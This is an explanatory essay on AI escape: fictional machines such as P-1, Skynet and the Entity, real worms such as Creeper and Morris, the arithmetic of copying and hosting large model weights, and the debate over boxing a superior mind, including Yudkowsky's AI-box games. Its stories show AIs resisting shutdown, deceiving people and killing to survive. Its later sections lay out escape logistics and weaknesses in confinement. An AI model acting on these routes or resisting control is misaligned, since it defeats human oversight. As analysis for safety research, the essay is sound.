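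Gregory Burgess is an aimless student at the University of Waterloo in Canada in 1974, when friends show him the university's IBM mainframe. He changes his subject to computer science. He then reads a real *Scientific American* article about matchboxes that learn to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and holds beads for the possible moves. After a lost game, the player removes beads for the moves that led to it, so the boxes gradually stop making those moves.

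Burgess wants a program that will learn to break into computers in a similar way. The one he writes looks for other computers over telecommunications lines, tries to get in, and records its failures so that it can improve. When it succeeds, it copies itself and everything it has learned to the new machine. Burgess keeps the program in an area of memory he calls "P-1".

The first version fails, the operators notice it, and the university expels Burgess. He then rents time on shared commercial computers and adds features to help the program avoid detection. This version spreads. When he realises that it is working, he sends another program to shut it down. P-1 stops answering him, and he concludes that it is dead, although a program designed to avoid detection could stop answering and still be running.

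P-1 grows for the next three years. It learns how telephone exchanges work and that both power cuts and people could destroy it. In 1977 Burgess, who now works at an American software firm, receives a message there. He takes it for a prank from someone at another terminal until he realises that he is talking to P-1. By then P-1 has taken over almost every computer in the United States, about 20,000 mainframes with a total of 5,800 megabytes of memory.

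P-1 explains that its wants began with Burgess's orders to look for more resources and to avoid detection. These were close enough to hunger and fear to start a mind growing, and once P-1 had enough memory, it became aware of itself.

This differs from Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, because Burgess gave P-1 no task other than spreading and hiding. The novel is therefore poor support for the idea that a harmless goal leads to escape, but it illustrates well what a programmer might get by asking for escape directly.

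By this point P-1 wants a safer home. It has found Pi-Delta, a secret government computer in a building that can run for long periods without outside help, but the security there is too good for P-1 to take control without a human accomplice. P-1 also wants a new kind of memory called Crysto, which is large and fast enough to hold all of P-1 in one place. It arranges grant money for Burgess, who sets up a company with his wife, Linda, and the memory's inventor, Dr. Hundley, to build a four-gigabyte unit.

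A navy investigator named Burke looks into the break-in at Pi-Delta, works out that the intruder is a program, and traces it to Burgess. Under threat of prison, Burgess and Hundley go to Pi-Delta and persuade P-1 to work there as a security monitor. P-1 draws up personality profiles of everyone it deals with, and decides from Burke's that he is dangerous. It alters a flight controller's screen so that the controller gives wrong instructions, and Burke's plane crashes.

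The military now decides to destroy P-1. P-1 tries to escape over the building's microwave links, but its attackers find out and destroy the antennas. It holds off the assault with explosives it has had placed around the site, then gives in to avoid further deaths. Soldiers reach the computer room and start laying charges. Burgess tries to stop them, and they kill him. P-1 sets off its remaining explosives, destroying the building and killing everyone in it.

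Some months later Linda goes to the computer laboratory at Waterloo and types "p 1" at a terminal. Nothing happens, and she turns to leave. Then the terminal prints "OOLCAY ITAY", Pig Latin for "cool it".

People twice believe they have got rid of P-1, and both times they are wrong because they cannot search every computer it might be on. P-1 is safest when it is scattered. It comes close to destruction only after it gathers in one building, where soldiers can do to it roughly what Bowman did to HAL. Ryan gives it a sensible motive for taking that risk, since a mind spread across thousands of small computers joined by slow lines would be slow.

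The least convincing condition in the novel is that P-1 has the means to keep running. In the computer magazine *BYTE* in 1981, Donald Byrd called it unrealistic to expect so much intelligence from IBM mainframes of the 1970s, and suggested that Ryan could have set the book in the 1990s and invented better ones. His objection is still sound. Many phones now have more working memory than P-1 had across the United States, and nobody worries that this will make a phone conscious.

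### Police for artificial minds

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the authorities already guard against AIs like P-1. AIs are legal but have built-in limits on their intelligence, and the Turing police watch for any that try to exceed them. Wintermute, an AI owned by a rich family that lives on a space station, wants to merge with the family's other AI, Neuromancer. The merger would create something far more intelligent than the law allows.

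Wintermute cannot remove its own limits, so it recruits criminals to do it. Its agent hires Case, a hacker whose former employers damaged his nerves so that he could no longer work. The agent has the damage repaired, but also has sacs of poison put into Case's bloodstream that will dissolve if he doesn't finish the job. When the Turing police arrest Case, Wintermute kills the officers, partly with the station's gardening machines.

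The last barrier is a word that somebody must speak at a terminal in the family's house, and Wintermute cannot learn it. Case breaks through the software defences while his partner Molly confronts a daughter of the family, who says the word. The two AIs merge and become, in effect, the whole network. Case asks the new mind what has changed, and it tells him that things are much the same.

In *Neuromancer*, Wintermute escapes because the family's founder built into it an urge to free itself and merge, without telling it why. It gets out by using people it has bribed, poisoned or deceived. The barriers it faces are the most carefully planned in any of these stories, and the one that holds longest is a secret kept only in a person's memory. After the merger, nobody tries to regain control of the new mind.

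The network in Gibson's novel is also a place. Users plug their brains into it and see data as lights in the dark. Borsch (1996), in *Information Technology New and Old*, describes it as a landscape that human minds share with intelligent software. A machine that leaves its computer in this setting has somewhere to go, which HAL did not. According to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, the novel started a trend for stories about software that can think and feel.

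### Skynet and the Entity

The *Terminator* films show Skynet before and after the spread of the internet. In *The Terminator* (1984), it is a set of American defence computers that a soldier from the future describes as "hooked into everything". It decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war. Skynet has more of a motive in *Terminator 2* (1991), where it becomes self-aware 25 days after the military puts it in charge of strategic defence, and its operators panic and try to turn it off. It responds by launching missiles at Russia, expecting Russia to fire back at the United States.

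This early Skynet does not need to escape because the military has already connected it to the weapons, as the president did with Colossus. People can fight it because it has bases and a defence grid they can attack. In the first film's future, a human army wins in 2029. In the second film, the heroes try to prevent the war by destroying the research behind Skynet, most of which is in one company's building.

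In *Terminator 3* (2003), a computer virus is spreading through the internet, and the military sends the AI Skynet to remove it, without knowing that the virus is Skynet. The heroes set out to blow up Skynet's core but discover that it has none, because it is software running on thousands of ordinary computers. They cannot stop the war from starting. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet is about to be released to the public as an operating system that links all their devices, and many people are looking forward to it.

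The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) is an AI called the Entity, which began as an American cyberweapon. Its makers planted it on a Russian submarine, but it tricked the crew into sinking their own vessel and escaped into the world's networks. It can fake voices and images and alter records, so intelligence agencies start copying their files onto paper. Most governments want to capture the Entity and use it, but the spy Ethan Hunt wants to destroy it.

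In the later film the Entity takes over the nuclear arsenals of one country after another. It plans to wipe out humanity and has chosen a protected data store in South Africa as the place where it will survive the war. Hunt's team recovers the Entity's original code from the wrecked submarine and combines it with a program written to cripple it. This drives the Entity into a small storage device at the data store. A thief named Grace pulls the device out at the right instant and later gives it to Hunt. The film ends much as Leinster's story did 79 years earlier, with the machine intact and in one man's possession.

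### What lets the machines out and what stops them

| Machine | Reason | Way out | Where it runs | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL (1968) | To protect its mission | None | One room on a spaceship | An astronaut removes its memory |
| Joe (1946) | To do its job well | The cable to the tank | Its own cabinet | A repairman unplugs it |
| Telephone network (1964) | None; it wakes by accident | Not needed | The world's exchanges and satellites | Nothing |
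| Colossus (1966) | To prevent war | A line that two governments approve | A fortified mountain, with Guardian as an ally | Nothing in the first novel |
| P-1 (1977) | Its programmer told it to spread and hide | Telecommunications lines | About 20,000 mainframes, then mainly one building | Soldiers attack the building, but some of it survives |
| Wintermute (1984) | An urge that its founder built in | Human accomplices | The whole network | Nothing |
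| Skynet (1984 and 1991) | It sees people as a threat | Not needed; the military connects it to the weapons | The defence network | A human army, decades later |
| Skynet (2003) | The same | It spreads as a virus | Thousands of ordinary computers | Nothing in that film |
| The Entity (2023 and 2025) | To survive and wipe out humanity | It gets off a submarine | The world's networks | Hunt's team traps it in a storage device |

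In these stories, people mostly win when the machine is in one place. HAL and Joe never leave theirs. P-1 and the Entity spread widely, but each story later provides a reason for the machine to be in a single building or device that a person can reach. People lose when the machine stays spread out, as Clarke's telephone network and the Skynet of 2003 do. Colossus is an exception because everybody knows where it is but nobody can get to it, and in the sequels people need help from Martians to disable it.

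Borsch draws a similar contrast in his discussion of older and newer fiction about technology. He argues that a state could control one giant machine, but no one authority can control a system of many small ones. He was writing about political power and thought the change was good for individuals, who could have their own machines. His reasoning also suggests that no one authority could switch off such a system, which would be a problem if it became dangerous.

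The writers give more attention to the machine's escape and the attempt to bring it back, which make good scenes, than to how it keeps running. None of these machines has to rent a computer or pass an identity check. P-1 borrows memory from 20,000 mainframes without slowing them enough for the operators to find it, and the Entity seems able to run on any system the plot requires.

### The networks that writers had in front of them

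Franklin observes that fictional computers took their size from real ones. The computers of the 1940s and 1950s were gigantic, so writers imagined still bigger ones that did the thinking for a whole society. Fictional networks also followed real ones. Leinster's tank combines a telephone exchange with a library. Clarke wrote about satellites joining up the telephone system soon after the first communications satellites went up. Jones has his machines tap the Moscow–Washington hotline, set up three years before the novel appeared. P-1 escapes through shared commercial mainframes. Gibson wrote when hackers had become a familiar subject, and Skynet became a virus once most of the audience had email.

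Writers have more often lagged behind the technology than anticipated it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says they struggled to keep up, citing John Wyndham, who had people using packs of punched cards in 2044. Leinster is the main exception, but even he predicted only the uses of a home computer correctly, not how it would work. The escape routes in these stories are therefore better evidence of the networks that existed when they were written than of how a future system might get out.

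The fiction has also had some influence on real computing. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, has named "Dial F for Frankenstein" as an inspiration, according to History of Information. Gibson and his followers also inspired computer scientists and interface designers, according to the Encyclopedia.

### Accident, fear and malice

Joe, who has a manufacturing fault and wants to be useful, and the telephone network, which has no plan, both do damage by accident. Colossus does what its makers asked, but more thoroughly than they intended. HAL has orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, and Franklin says the conflict between its logical nature and "a programmed lie" drives it mad. But HAL kills the crew because they plan to disconnect it, which looks like fear. P-1 describes its own motive as something close to fear, and the Skynet of 1991 attacks when its operators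 try to shut it down.

Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is an extreme case, in which the machine hates people. The American, Russian and Chinese military computers merge into one mind, which kills everyone on Earth except five people and keeps those five alive to torture them. Franklin considers it the masterpiece among stories about computers taking over.

These motives did not appear in that order. Ellison's torturing computer appeared a year before HAL, and artificial brains were already going mad and attacking their creators in the pulp magazines of the 1920s and 1930s. Leinster's narrator makes fun of them in 1946, saying that Joe is nothing like the "ambitious robots you read about".

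Malice is also the motive that arguments about real machines support least. An agent that resists shutdown to finish its work has no reason to torture anyone, and it would ignore people who were not in its way. Fear fits the arguments better, at least in its effects, because a machine that only calculates what it would lose by being shut down may act the same way as one that is afraid. Joe and Colossus fit best, because neither hates or fears anyone and both cause harm by doing a job too well.

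Critics have complained that the genre's machines are too human. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that stories about computers becoming self-aware "inevitably tend to the anthropocentric", and Franklin mentions a 1969 essay in which the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem attacked the facile treatment of thinking machines, especially by British and American writers. The complaint fits Clarke's story, in which a telephone network cries like a baby for no obvious reason. It applies less to Leinster's, because Joe has a name and some ambition but wants only to do its job well.

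### Machines that escape and do no harm

Some writers have treated a machine's escape from its owners' control as a good thing. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer called Mike belongs to the authority that governs a penal colony on the Moon. The authority keeps giving it more jobs and hardware until it becomes conscious. Only the technician who looks after it notices, and the two become friends. Mike joins the colonists' revolt against Earth and helps them win. Franklin thinks this may be the most sympathetic role for a computer in the fiction of the period.

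This is a disaster for the authority, whose main computer has stopped taking its orders and is working for the rebels. The reader doesn't mind, because the authority is a tyranny and Mike is likeable. But Heinlein seems to have seen that a computer with so much power would be awkward for the free society that follows. Near the end of the war an explosion damages Mike, leaving a powerful but ordinary machine that never speaks to its friend again.

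Isaac Asimov worried less about this. The Encyclopedia describes him as consistently favourable to the idea of a society run by machines, from his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) onwards.

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), the AIs escape more completely than in any of the frightening stories. Theodore, a lonely man in Los Angeles, buys an operating system that calls itself Samantha, and they fall in love. Samantha learns much faster than he does. One day she stops answering him, and when she comes back she explains that she and other operating systems have designed an upgrade that lets them run without physical hardware. Theodore then asks for the first time whether she talks to anyone else. She admits she is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and is in love with 641 of them. Later the operating systems all leave together.

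The machine in John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935) leaves in a similar way, but it does so for the sake of the people it has been looking after, who would otherwise stagnate from relying on it. Samantha leaves because she has outgrown Theodore. She has a way out and somewhere else to run, she takes nothing that anyone else needs, and nobody in the film tries to bring her back.

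## Worms and other real programs that spread by themselves

In 1971, six years before *The Adolescence of P-1* appeared, programmers wrote the first program that could move between computers by itself. Neither it nor the programs that followed had any intelligence. They did exactly what their programmers had written, including the mistakes. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that runs on its own and can send complete working copies of itself to other machines. A virus adds itself to another program and runs only when that program does, though newspapers often use "virus" for both.

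### Creeper and Reaper

Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper to show that a running program could move to another computer on the Arpanet. His colleague Ray Tomlinson explained in OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014) that a program might do better to leave a busy machine on the east coast for one on the west coast, where it was still early morning, or to go to the machine that held the data it needed. Creeper itself did nothing useful. According to *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982), it would start to print a file, stop, transfer itself and its unfinished work to another machine, and start running there.

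Thomas's version occupied one machine at a time. Tomlinson wrote another that sometimes left a copy behind, with the idea that a program might split in two when it found more data elsewhere. Each copy would stop when it had finished. But he could see that a bug might prevent this, for instance if a copy failed to recognise data it had already dealt with and went on jumping and copying forever. That possibility led him to write Reaper, a program that went round the network shutting down copies of Creeper. (Asked directly about his motive, he said he had only wanted the satisfaction of having done it.)

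Nothing went wrong with Creeper, which could run only where operators had agreed to install the project's software. That limited it to about 28 machines, and the programmers ran it only a few times. Reaper could easily visit that many machines unless a fault cut off part of the network. Many accounts call Creeper the first computer virus, but Tomlinson objected to the word "infected", rightly, since the operators were his collaborators.

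### Brunner's tapeworm

In *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), the British novelist John Brunner imagined a program that nobody could shut down. His hero, Nicky Haflinger, evades an authoritarian American government by rewriting his identity in the national computer network. He later releases a "tapeworm", a segmented program that grows as it travels. If somebody disables one segment, the others replace it from a copy stored elsewhere. One character reports that nothing will kill it "short of demolishing the net", which nobody can do because the country depends on the network, much as businesses depend on the tank in Leinster's story.

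Brunner's readers are supposed to be glad that the worm is unstoppable, because it makes public what the powerful have kept secret. The self-spreading program in David Gerrold's *When Harlie Was One* (1972) is less admirable. In Spafford's summary of the novel, a scientist writes a program called VIRUS that spreads between computers, and plans to sell the cure. Then noise on a telephone line alters a copy of VIRUS, and the cure stops working.

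### The Xerox worm

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, which had more than 100 small computers on a local network, most of them idle at night. To use the idle machines as one large computer, they wrote programs that could spread to as many machines as a job needed and release them when people came to work. They had compared an earlier version of the idea to *The Blob*, a film about a creature that grows by absorbing whatever it touches. A colleague pointed out the resemblance to Brunner's novel after the experiments had begun, so the novel seems to have given them the word "worm" rather than the idea.

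Each segment of a worm ran on one machine and exchanged status reports with the others. If a segment stopped reporting, the others treated it as lost and started a replacement on another idle machine. A user could reclaim a machine at any time by restarting it. The worms had no code for writing to a machine's local disk, so they could not damage files stored there.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to test this mechanism. By the next morning, dozens of machines had crashed. When they restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself again and the machine crashed again. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted on its way between machines, rather as in Gerrold's story. Every machine that received the bad copy crashed, which left the worm short of a segment, so it copied itself to another machine. Nobody could tell where in the large building it was still running,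 and some of the machines were behind locked doors.

Shoch and Hupp had worried vaguely about something like this and had built in a special message that told every segment to stop. They sent it that morning, and the worm stopped. It left 100 crashed machines around the building, which people had to restart in person because the machines could not receive instructions over the network.

The stop signal worked because the researchers had included it beforehand and the segments still running could obey it. If the corruption had affected the instructions that handled the signal, the researchers would have had to search the building.

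A worm could also grow too large without any copying error. Suppose a worm has two segments, at opposite ends of a cable, and somebody temporarily disconnects the cable in the middle. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other and starts a replacement, so when the cable is reconnected there are two worms with two segments each. The program isn't faulty, since each segment responded correctly to the information it had. Larger worms were also harder to coordinate, because every segment reported to every other. In a worm with *n* segments, each update takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, which is 6 for three segments but 9,900 for a hundred.

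The researchers made the worms exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that repeatedly failed to receive reports would shut down, on the assumption that it was the faulty one. The researchers also wrote a "worm watcher" that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a limit. After the test period the worms ran without trouble until somebody stopped them, and one ran for more than a month. The worms displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, telephoned people at times they had requested, and tested the network's connections on up to 120 machines.

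The press made the crash sound worse than it was. The Christian Science Monitor's *The worm that invades computers* said in 1981 that the program destroyed whatever was running on the computers it entered, and compared it with *Bugs*, a forthcoming novel by Theodore Roszak about an infestation that halts modern society. Shoch and Hupp's worm spread only to idle machines, most of which were running only a memory test. But the article also explained that the worm could run on only one type of computer and network, so it could not spread outside the laboratory.

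### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a 22-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet, which then mostly served American researchers. He released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide where it came from. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the ruling in his case by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, says he wanted to demonstrate how poor the network's security was. He meant the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and attract no attention.

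Before the trial, Spafford warned in *The Internet Worm* (1989) against guessing Morris's motive from the program alone. The program contained no instructions to damage anything, but it also had no way to halt its own spread and included measures to avoid capture. Those features make it hard to believe that Morris released it by accident.

Morris's mistake was in a rule meant to limit the number of copies. Before copying itself to a machine, the worm checked whether the machine already had a copy, and if so, it normally didn't add another. But Morris expected programmers to protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven.

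This rule's effect depends on how often copies of the worm check each machine. At one check a day, a machine would pick up about one extra copy a week, and restarting it, which operators typically did every week or two, would clear them all. At 70 checks an hour, it would pick up 10 extra copies an hour. Each extra copy also checks other machines, so the rate of checks keeps rising. Morris had badly underestimated this rate, and machines filled up with copies until they slowed down or stopped. Spafford describes the rule a little differently, with one copy in seven never checking for others, but the result is the same.

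The worm started some time after 5 p.m. on Wednesday, and by early Thursday it had reached thousands of machines. When Morris realised what was happening, he called a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. The message arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Meanwhile programmers at Berkeley and MIT had captured copies to study. By 5 a.m. on Thursday the Berkeley group had published interim steps to stop the spread, and by about 9 p.m. researchers at Purdue University had published another simple method. Most sites had got rid of the worm by Friday evening, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress.

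Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves and so missed the instructions for removing the worm. Spafford reports that some were still disconnected three weeks later. Others recovered quickly. Metzger (1998) recalled on a security mailing list that staff at Bellcore, a telephone research company, shut down most of its network that morning and had most of it running again the same evening.

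Newspapers reported that the worm had infected 6,000 computers, and writers still repeat the figure. GAO traced it to an estimate that 10 percent of MIT's machines were infected. Somebody then applied that percentage to the whole internet of about 60,000 computers, although the proportion of vulnerable machines varied from site to site. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network thought the true number was between 1,000 and 3,000. He put the cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

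The worm destroyed no files, and most of the cost was lost computing and staff time. But experts told GAO that with a few changes the worm could have erased files, or altered them without anyone noticing for weeks. A jury convicted Morris of a federal computer crime, and the judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991. After the worm and another break-in a few weeks later, the Defense Department's research agency set up a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to such emergencies.

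Both Morris and the Xerox researchers tried to stop their worms by sending a message over the network the worms were using. The Xerox message worked because the local network was still running and the worm's segments were programmed to stop when they received it. Morris had to persuade hundreds of strangers to act, and his own program had blocked the connections he needed to reach them.

### Morris's copy of *The Shockwave Rider*

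Within days, reporters connected the worm with Brunner's novel. The Los Angeles Times' *Was Science-Fiction Novel Germ of a Computer Virus?* reported that Morris's mother had called the book her son's primer on computer viruses when he was a teenager, and one of the most tattered books in his room. The newspaper telephoned Brunner, who said he would like to give Morris dinner and question him about computers. He thought Morris might have done the public a service by reminding governments how fragile a computerised society is.

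Brunner accepted that his book might have laid "a gunpowder trail", but doubted that it had taught Morris much. He remarked that when it is steam engine time, somebody is bound to invent the steam engine. Thomas and Tomlinson had written Creeper before the novel appeared, which supports his view.

The tattered copy is good evidence that Morris liked the novel, but only weak evidence that it led him to write a worm. His father was a senior computer security expert, so Morris could have learned about the subject at home, and Shoch and Hupp had described working worms in a leading computer science journal six years earlier. The novel contains no usable method, and Shoch and Hupp thought a worm like Brunner's was "quite beyond our current capabilities". Morris also did not share Haflinger's purpose. His worm revealed no secrets, and the Los Angeles Times found no sign that he meant it as a political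 protest. At most, the novel may have made the idea attractive to Morris as a teenager, and he later had the skill to try it.

### Tierra: evolving programs inside a simulated computer

Around 1990 Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, set out to write self-copying programs that would change. In his system, Tierra, short programs copied themselves within a computer's memory, with occasional random errors. When the memory filled up, a routine Ray called the reaper deleted programs, starting mostly with the oldest and the most error-prone. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions, but none of its descendants. These soon included one of 45 instructions that could copy itself only by using its neighbours' copying code. Others then evolved resistance to these parasites.

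Ray originally considered running the programs directly on a real computer. In *Artificial Life* (1992), the technology journalist Steven Levy recounts that researchers in New Mexico who studied lifelike programs were alarmed that evolving programs might get loose, and urged him to contain them. Ray built a simulated computer whose instructions no real processor could run, so outside the simulation his programs were only data, as harmless as a letter in a word processor.

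No general method can predict what every program will do, and programs that nobody wrote would be especially hard to predict. Ray's containment limited what the programs could reach, whatever they turned into, so it did not depend on predicting them. It could have failed if the simulator had a fault, or if someone deliberately translated a program into a form that real machines could run.

In the mid-1990s Ray proposed putting Tierra on thousands of volunteers' computers across the internet, as a kind of nature reserve. The programs would use spare computing time and move between machines, for instance to wherever it was night. Ray intended to link only the simulated computers, so a program could travel from one simulation to the next but, unlike a worm, could not run directly on the machine underneath. Owners would also have chosen to install the software, as the people running Creeper's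 host machines did. The versions he and his colleagues eventually ran used much smaller networks.

This form of containment is hard to apply to an AI agent, because an agent that is supposed to send email or edit a company's files has to affect something outside its sandbox. Ray only wanted to watch Tierra's programs, so they never needed to leave the simulation.

### Moving a worm and moving a model

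The worms of the 1970s and 1980s could run on the ordinary computers they reached. A large AI model can't, because of the size of its weights. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, as its weights are also called. At 2 bytes each, they come to:

1.05 trillion × 2 bytes = 2.1 trillion bytes, or 2.1 terabytes

A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second would take 16,800 seconds, or about 4.7 hours, to send the 2,100-gigabyte file, since each byte is 8 bits. To run at a useful speed, the model also has to fit in the memory of specialised processors. If each has 80 gigabytes, storing the weights takes 27 processors (2,100 ÷ 80 = 26.25). Running the model takes somewhat more memory, because it also has to hold the text it is working on.

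Morris's worm had a 99-line starter program and a larger main program. Even if the whole worm took up 100 kilobytes, an assumed round figure, the model is 21 million times as large. A typical Arpanet line of the 1980s carried 56,000 bits a second, so sending the worm would have taken about 14 seconds and sending the model nine and a half years.

| What moves | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Processors needed to hold it |
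|---|---|---|---|
| A worm (assumed size) | 100 kilobytes | Under a millisecond | None; an ordinary computer will do |
| A model of 8 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each | 16 gigabytes | About 2 minutes | 1 |
| A model of 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each | 140 gigabytes | About 19 minutes | 2 |
| Mistral Large 4, at half a byte each | 525 gigabytes | 70 minutes | 7 |
| Mistral Large 4, at 2 bytes each | 2.1 terabytes | 4.7 hours | 27 |

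A model of this size therefore has much more difficulty getting the means to keep running than a worm did. It cannot run on idle office computers. It needs expensive processors, which are usually in data centres where somebody pays for them and may notice if they are busy. Spreading is harder still. If every copy took 4.7 hours to make one more, a single copy could become 32 in a day, but those 32 would occupy 864 processors. Investigators looking for the copies could start with the owners of such equipment, whereas P-1's pursuers would have had to search every computer on the internet.

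Smaller models weaken this point. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one processor, and compressed versions run on a good home computer. Small models are usually less capable, so they may be worse at finding money or avoiding detection, but developers keep improving them. Large models can also be compressed. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces the number of processors needed from 27 to 7, usually with some loss of quality. The uncompressed file would fit on 11 newer processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each.

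An escaped model could rent this equipment from cloud companies by the hour. At an assumed price of $2 an hour each, 27 processors would cost about $1,300 a day, which a small business or a successful thief could afford. Hardware would then be less of an obstacle than getting an account, passing the identity checks and continuing to pay. Researchers now include these steps in tests of self-replication.

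Some AI agents could spread without copying the model they use. An agent's software, instructions and stored notes may be as small as a computer worm, and a copy of them could send requests to a model that a company already runs for paying customers. The copy would need only an ordinary computer and a working account. It would also be easier to stop than an agent that runs its own copy of the model, because the company could close the account if it could identify which one the agent was using.

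## The dispute over whether a superior mind could be confined

Confinement, also called boxing, means cutting an AI system off from the world except for a narrow channel, such as a screen on which it answers questions. If confinement worked on a mind far more intelligent than any person, developers could build such a mind before they knew how to give it safe goals. The machine would not have to be docile, as I. J. Good required, because even a hostile one could not escape.

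### Drexler and Vinge

Eric Drexler, an American engineer best known for his work on molecular machines, was optimistic about confinement. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, cites Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) and reports his view that machines of superhuman intelligence will arrive soon, but that people can confine them, examine their results and use those results safely. Drexler similarly wanted engineers to test molecular machines in sealed laboratories. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes a later stage of that plan, in which an experimental device that passes inspection becomes an approved product that anyone can use.

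The plan works best for answers that are easier to check than to find. It may take a while to find two whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can check in seconds that 83 and 97 do, even if a hostile machine supplied them. A recipe for a new drug is much harder to check, because a trial takes years and may miss a harm that appears only later.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own homes, with only limited access to data from outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over a period of years, as the prisoner experiences them, he had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to escape. Those years would pass very quickly for the masters:

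1 minute × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 minutes, or about 1.9 years

1 week × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 weeks, or about 19,000 years

A guard who took half an hour for lunch would leave the prisoner alone for 57 years.

The analogy holds only if the prisoner wants to leave and a way out exists. A person locked in a house would want to leave, but a machine might not. If there is no way out, more time to think does not help, just as a chess player with a thousand years for each move cannot save a game that is already lost.

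Extra speed also gives the prisoner more time to think but no more facts. If the guard takes a minute to answer each question, the prisoner waits 1.9 years for every answer. After a week of constant questioning, it has had 19,000 years to think about roughly 10,000 replies. A slow prisoner could have received the same replies in that week. How much this matters depends on how much a mind can work out from very little data, and nobody has been able to test that for a mind of this kind.

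The guards also control the computer that the prisoner thinks with, which Vinge's example leaves out. They could run it slowly or pause it whenever they weren't watching. An ordinary chatbot already does no computing between messages. But guards who slow the machine down lose much of the benefit they built it for, and a hard question might take the equivalent of centuries of thought to answer.

Vinge worried less about human-like minds that merely ran faster than about minds that would differ from people roughly as people differ from dogs. He called the faster kind "weakly superhuman" and expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. His strongest reason for doubting confinement is also his vaguest, because he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what a mind that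 far beyond ours would be like.

Vinge considered building rules into the machine's mind as another way to confine it. He objected that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less capable than one without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous kind. The same objection applies to a box, since a company whose machine can only answer questions on a screen may lose business to a rival whose machine can act. Drexler could therefore be right that confinement is possible even if Vinge is right that people would not keep it up.

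### Whether a useful system can be sealed

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter kind of box in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Developers would create AI systems inside a simulated world and let no information pass into or out of it. Chalmers argued that a completely "leakproof" system of this kind would be pointless. To be useful or even interesting to people, a system must have some effect on them. They must at least be able to observe it, and observing it lets information out.

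He still thought simulated worlds were a sensible precaution in the early stages, because people could study how the systems behaved before deciding whether to have more contact with them.

Even Tierra leaked by Chalmers's standard, because Thomas Ray watched the programs in his simulated computer and published what he saw. The leak was harmless because those short programs could not represent a reader, let alone try to influence one. A system that can model its readers could use each output to influence them as well as to answer their questions.

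Developers can still limit how much information a confined AI gives out. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to let a confined AI answer only yes or no. Twenty such answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so even this narrow channel could be useful. But people would still have to trust the answers. If an engineer built a bridge because the AI answered that it would hold, a wrong answer could kill people.

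### Role-playing the machine and its guard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit, believed that a superior mind could persuade a person to release it even if it could communicate only by text. Many people who favoured confinement did not see the guard as a problem, since a guard can always say no. In *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), Yudkowsky described testing this in private online chats, where he played the AI and an opponent played the gatekeeper. They had to talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not agreed to release the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay him. He offered $10 to Nathan Russell in March 2002 and $20 to David McFadzean in July, and both agreed to release the AI.

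After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down fuller rules, which he said he had already followed voluntarily. The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper anything in the real world, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper actually decides to let the AI out. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but must keep talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

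In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported three more games, against people who had offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped playing because he disliked how losing affected him. Overall, he won three of his five games.

Five games are too few to show much about how often gatekeepers give in. With three releases in five games, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the release rate is about 15 to 95 percent. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, there would be about one chance in 40 of three or more releases, and at the top there would be about the same chance of three or fewer. The calculation also treats the games as five independent trials with the same chance of release, but the opponents and the stakes changed, and Yudkowsky chose to stop after two losses.

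He also chose his opponents. By his own account, he wanted people who seriously proposed to confine a superhuman AI and who said they could not imagine being persuaded to release it. He thought the people in the last three games were merely curious. Neither group resembles trained laboratory staff, and nobody knows whether such staff would do better.

The secrecy makes the results still harder to interpret. Yudkowsky said he kept the transcripts private because anyone who read one could say that they would not have fallen for it. This is a fair point about readers, but without the transcripts nobody outside the experiment can judge whether the gatekeeper took the part seriously or whether the same approach would work on another person. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

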